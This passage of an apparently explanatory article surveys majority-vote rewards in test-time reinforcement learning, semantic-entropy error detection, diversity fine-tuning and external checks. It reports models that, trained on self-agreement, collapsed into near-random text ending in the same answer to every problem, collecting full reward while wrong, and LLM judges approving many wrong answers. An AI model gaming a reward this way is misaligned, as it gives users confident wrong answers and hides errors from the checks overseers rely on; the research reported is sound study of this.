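The method can work even when most labels are wrong. At the start of training on AIME, only 37% of the labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were. The most common answer made up just 16.6% of the outputs, so most wrong outputs differed from the label and correctly got no reward. In the bridge example, by contrast, nearly all the rewards are wrong. With 1932 as the label, six wrong answers get a reward and three right ones do not. Only the answer 1930, which is also wrong, is correctly given no reward.

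Cordero-Encinar and Duncan show what this reward does to the answers. If the most common answer has probability p, the best policy under the reward gives it

p′ = p e^(1/β) / [1 + p(e^(1/β) − 1)]

where a smaller β lets training move the model further from its starting point. With β = 0.5, the probability of 1932 rises from 0.60 to 0.92, and the semantic entropy falls from 0.90 to 0.33 nats. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) argues that continued training drives the top answer's probability to 1, whether or not it is right. When the top two answers are close, chance can decide which one training reinforces. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that such labels may change if the model draws new samples.

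Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* that rewarding a model for matching the majority of its own answers at first improved it about as fast as rewarding it with true labels. On a set of 17,398 mathematics problems, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem.

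*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that worked out that a sugar solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to another science question, about a spinning wheel. The model received the full reward both times because all its outputs agreed.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, found the same rise and fall with other rewards based on a model's own confidence or agreement. The timing depended mainly on how well the model's initial confidence matched correctness. Training on small data sets avoided the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping training early, using a small labelled set to find the peak.

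Training on agreement also makes agreement less useful as a warning. *From the Inside Out* (2026) compared training on votes with training on true answers. It found that agreement rose much faster with votes, and that training on votes favoured consistent wrong answers. The error rate for a threshold set before the training is therefore no longer known. In the example of 200 cases, many of the 36 errors that scored below 0.8 could now score above it, so the team would need new outputs and new labels to measure the error rate again.

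### Training for diversity

In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (July 2026), Li, Dai and Li tried the reverse. They found that on one data set, Llama 3 8B gave identical text in all ten runs for about 12% of its wrong answers, so semantic entropy could not flag them.

The first method trains the model on several wordings of each right answer. The second trains it to prefer a list of varied wordings over a repetitive list. All the wordings in a set have the same meaning, so the training does not teach the model to give conflicting answers. Both methods aim to produce a model that varies its wording but keeps to one meaning when it has learned the answer, and drifts between meanings when it has not.

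The results partly support this. With the threshold set to accept 80% of right answers, the first method cut the share of errors that also passed from 33.7% to 19.0% on NQ-Open, a set of real search queries, and from 30.3% to 22.4% on SQuAD. These are the results for Llama 3 8B on trivia questions:

| Training | AUROC of semantic entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.778 | 69.3% |
| Ordinary, one wording per answer | 0.775 | 55.5% |
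| Several wordings | 0.807 | 60.8% |
| Preference for varied lists | 0.816 | 69.5% |

Training on several wordings made errors easier to detect but also more common, while the preference method did not make them more common here. Detection did not always improve. On NQ-Open, ordinary training gave Llama an AUROC of 0.745, better than training on several wordings (0.711) and about the same as the preference method (0.746). Li and colleagues did not test models that had already collapsed under a voting reward, so it is unknown whether diversity training could restore the signal in those models. Even after diversity training, about one error in five passed the threshold.

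### Checks to add to agreement

An external check can catch an error that every run repeats.

| Output | Check | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Run it against tests | The tests miss a case |
| Statement of fact | Compare it with a source | The source is wrong or does not cover the point |
| Number | Recalculate it with a program | The formula is wrong |
| Proof | Run it through a proof checker, which verifies every step | The formal statement differs from the intended one |

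Checks also improve selection. If each run has a 30% chance of giving 1934, ten runs will include it at least once 97% of the time. A vote would usually return 1932, but checking the answers against a reliable record of the opening date would identify 1934 as correct even if only one run gave it. For the sugar solution, multiplying 0.2 moles by 342 grams per mole gives 68.4 grams, which shows that the unanimous answer of 0 is wrong.

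Asking a language model to judge an output is a poor substitute for a stability score. In *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, a model used as a judge approved 38% to 94% of wrong answers. For programs written by GPT-4.1, its approval rate was 27 percentage points higher than the share that passed the tests.

How much a source check helps depends on the source. When Wind and colleagues gave 34 models a short explanation by a clinician who knew the right answer, average accuracy rose from 73.5% to 94.1%, and dangerous overconfidence fell from 8.0% to 1.6%. This is a best case, since real users do not have such explanations. Passages from a single search of a radiology reference site raised accuracy only to 76.0% and lowered dangerous overconfidence to 5.7%. A search in several steps raised accuracy to 78.1% but left dangerous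 overconfidence at 8.0%.
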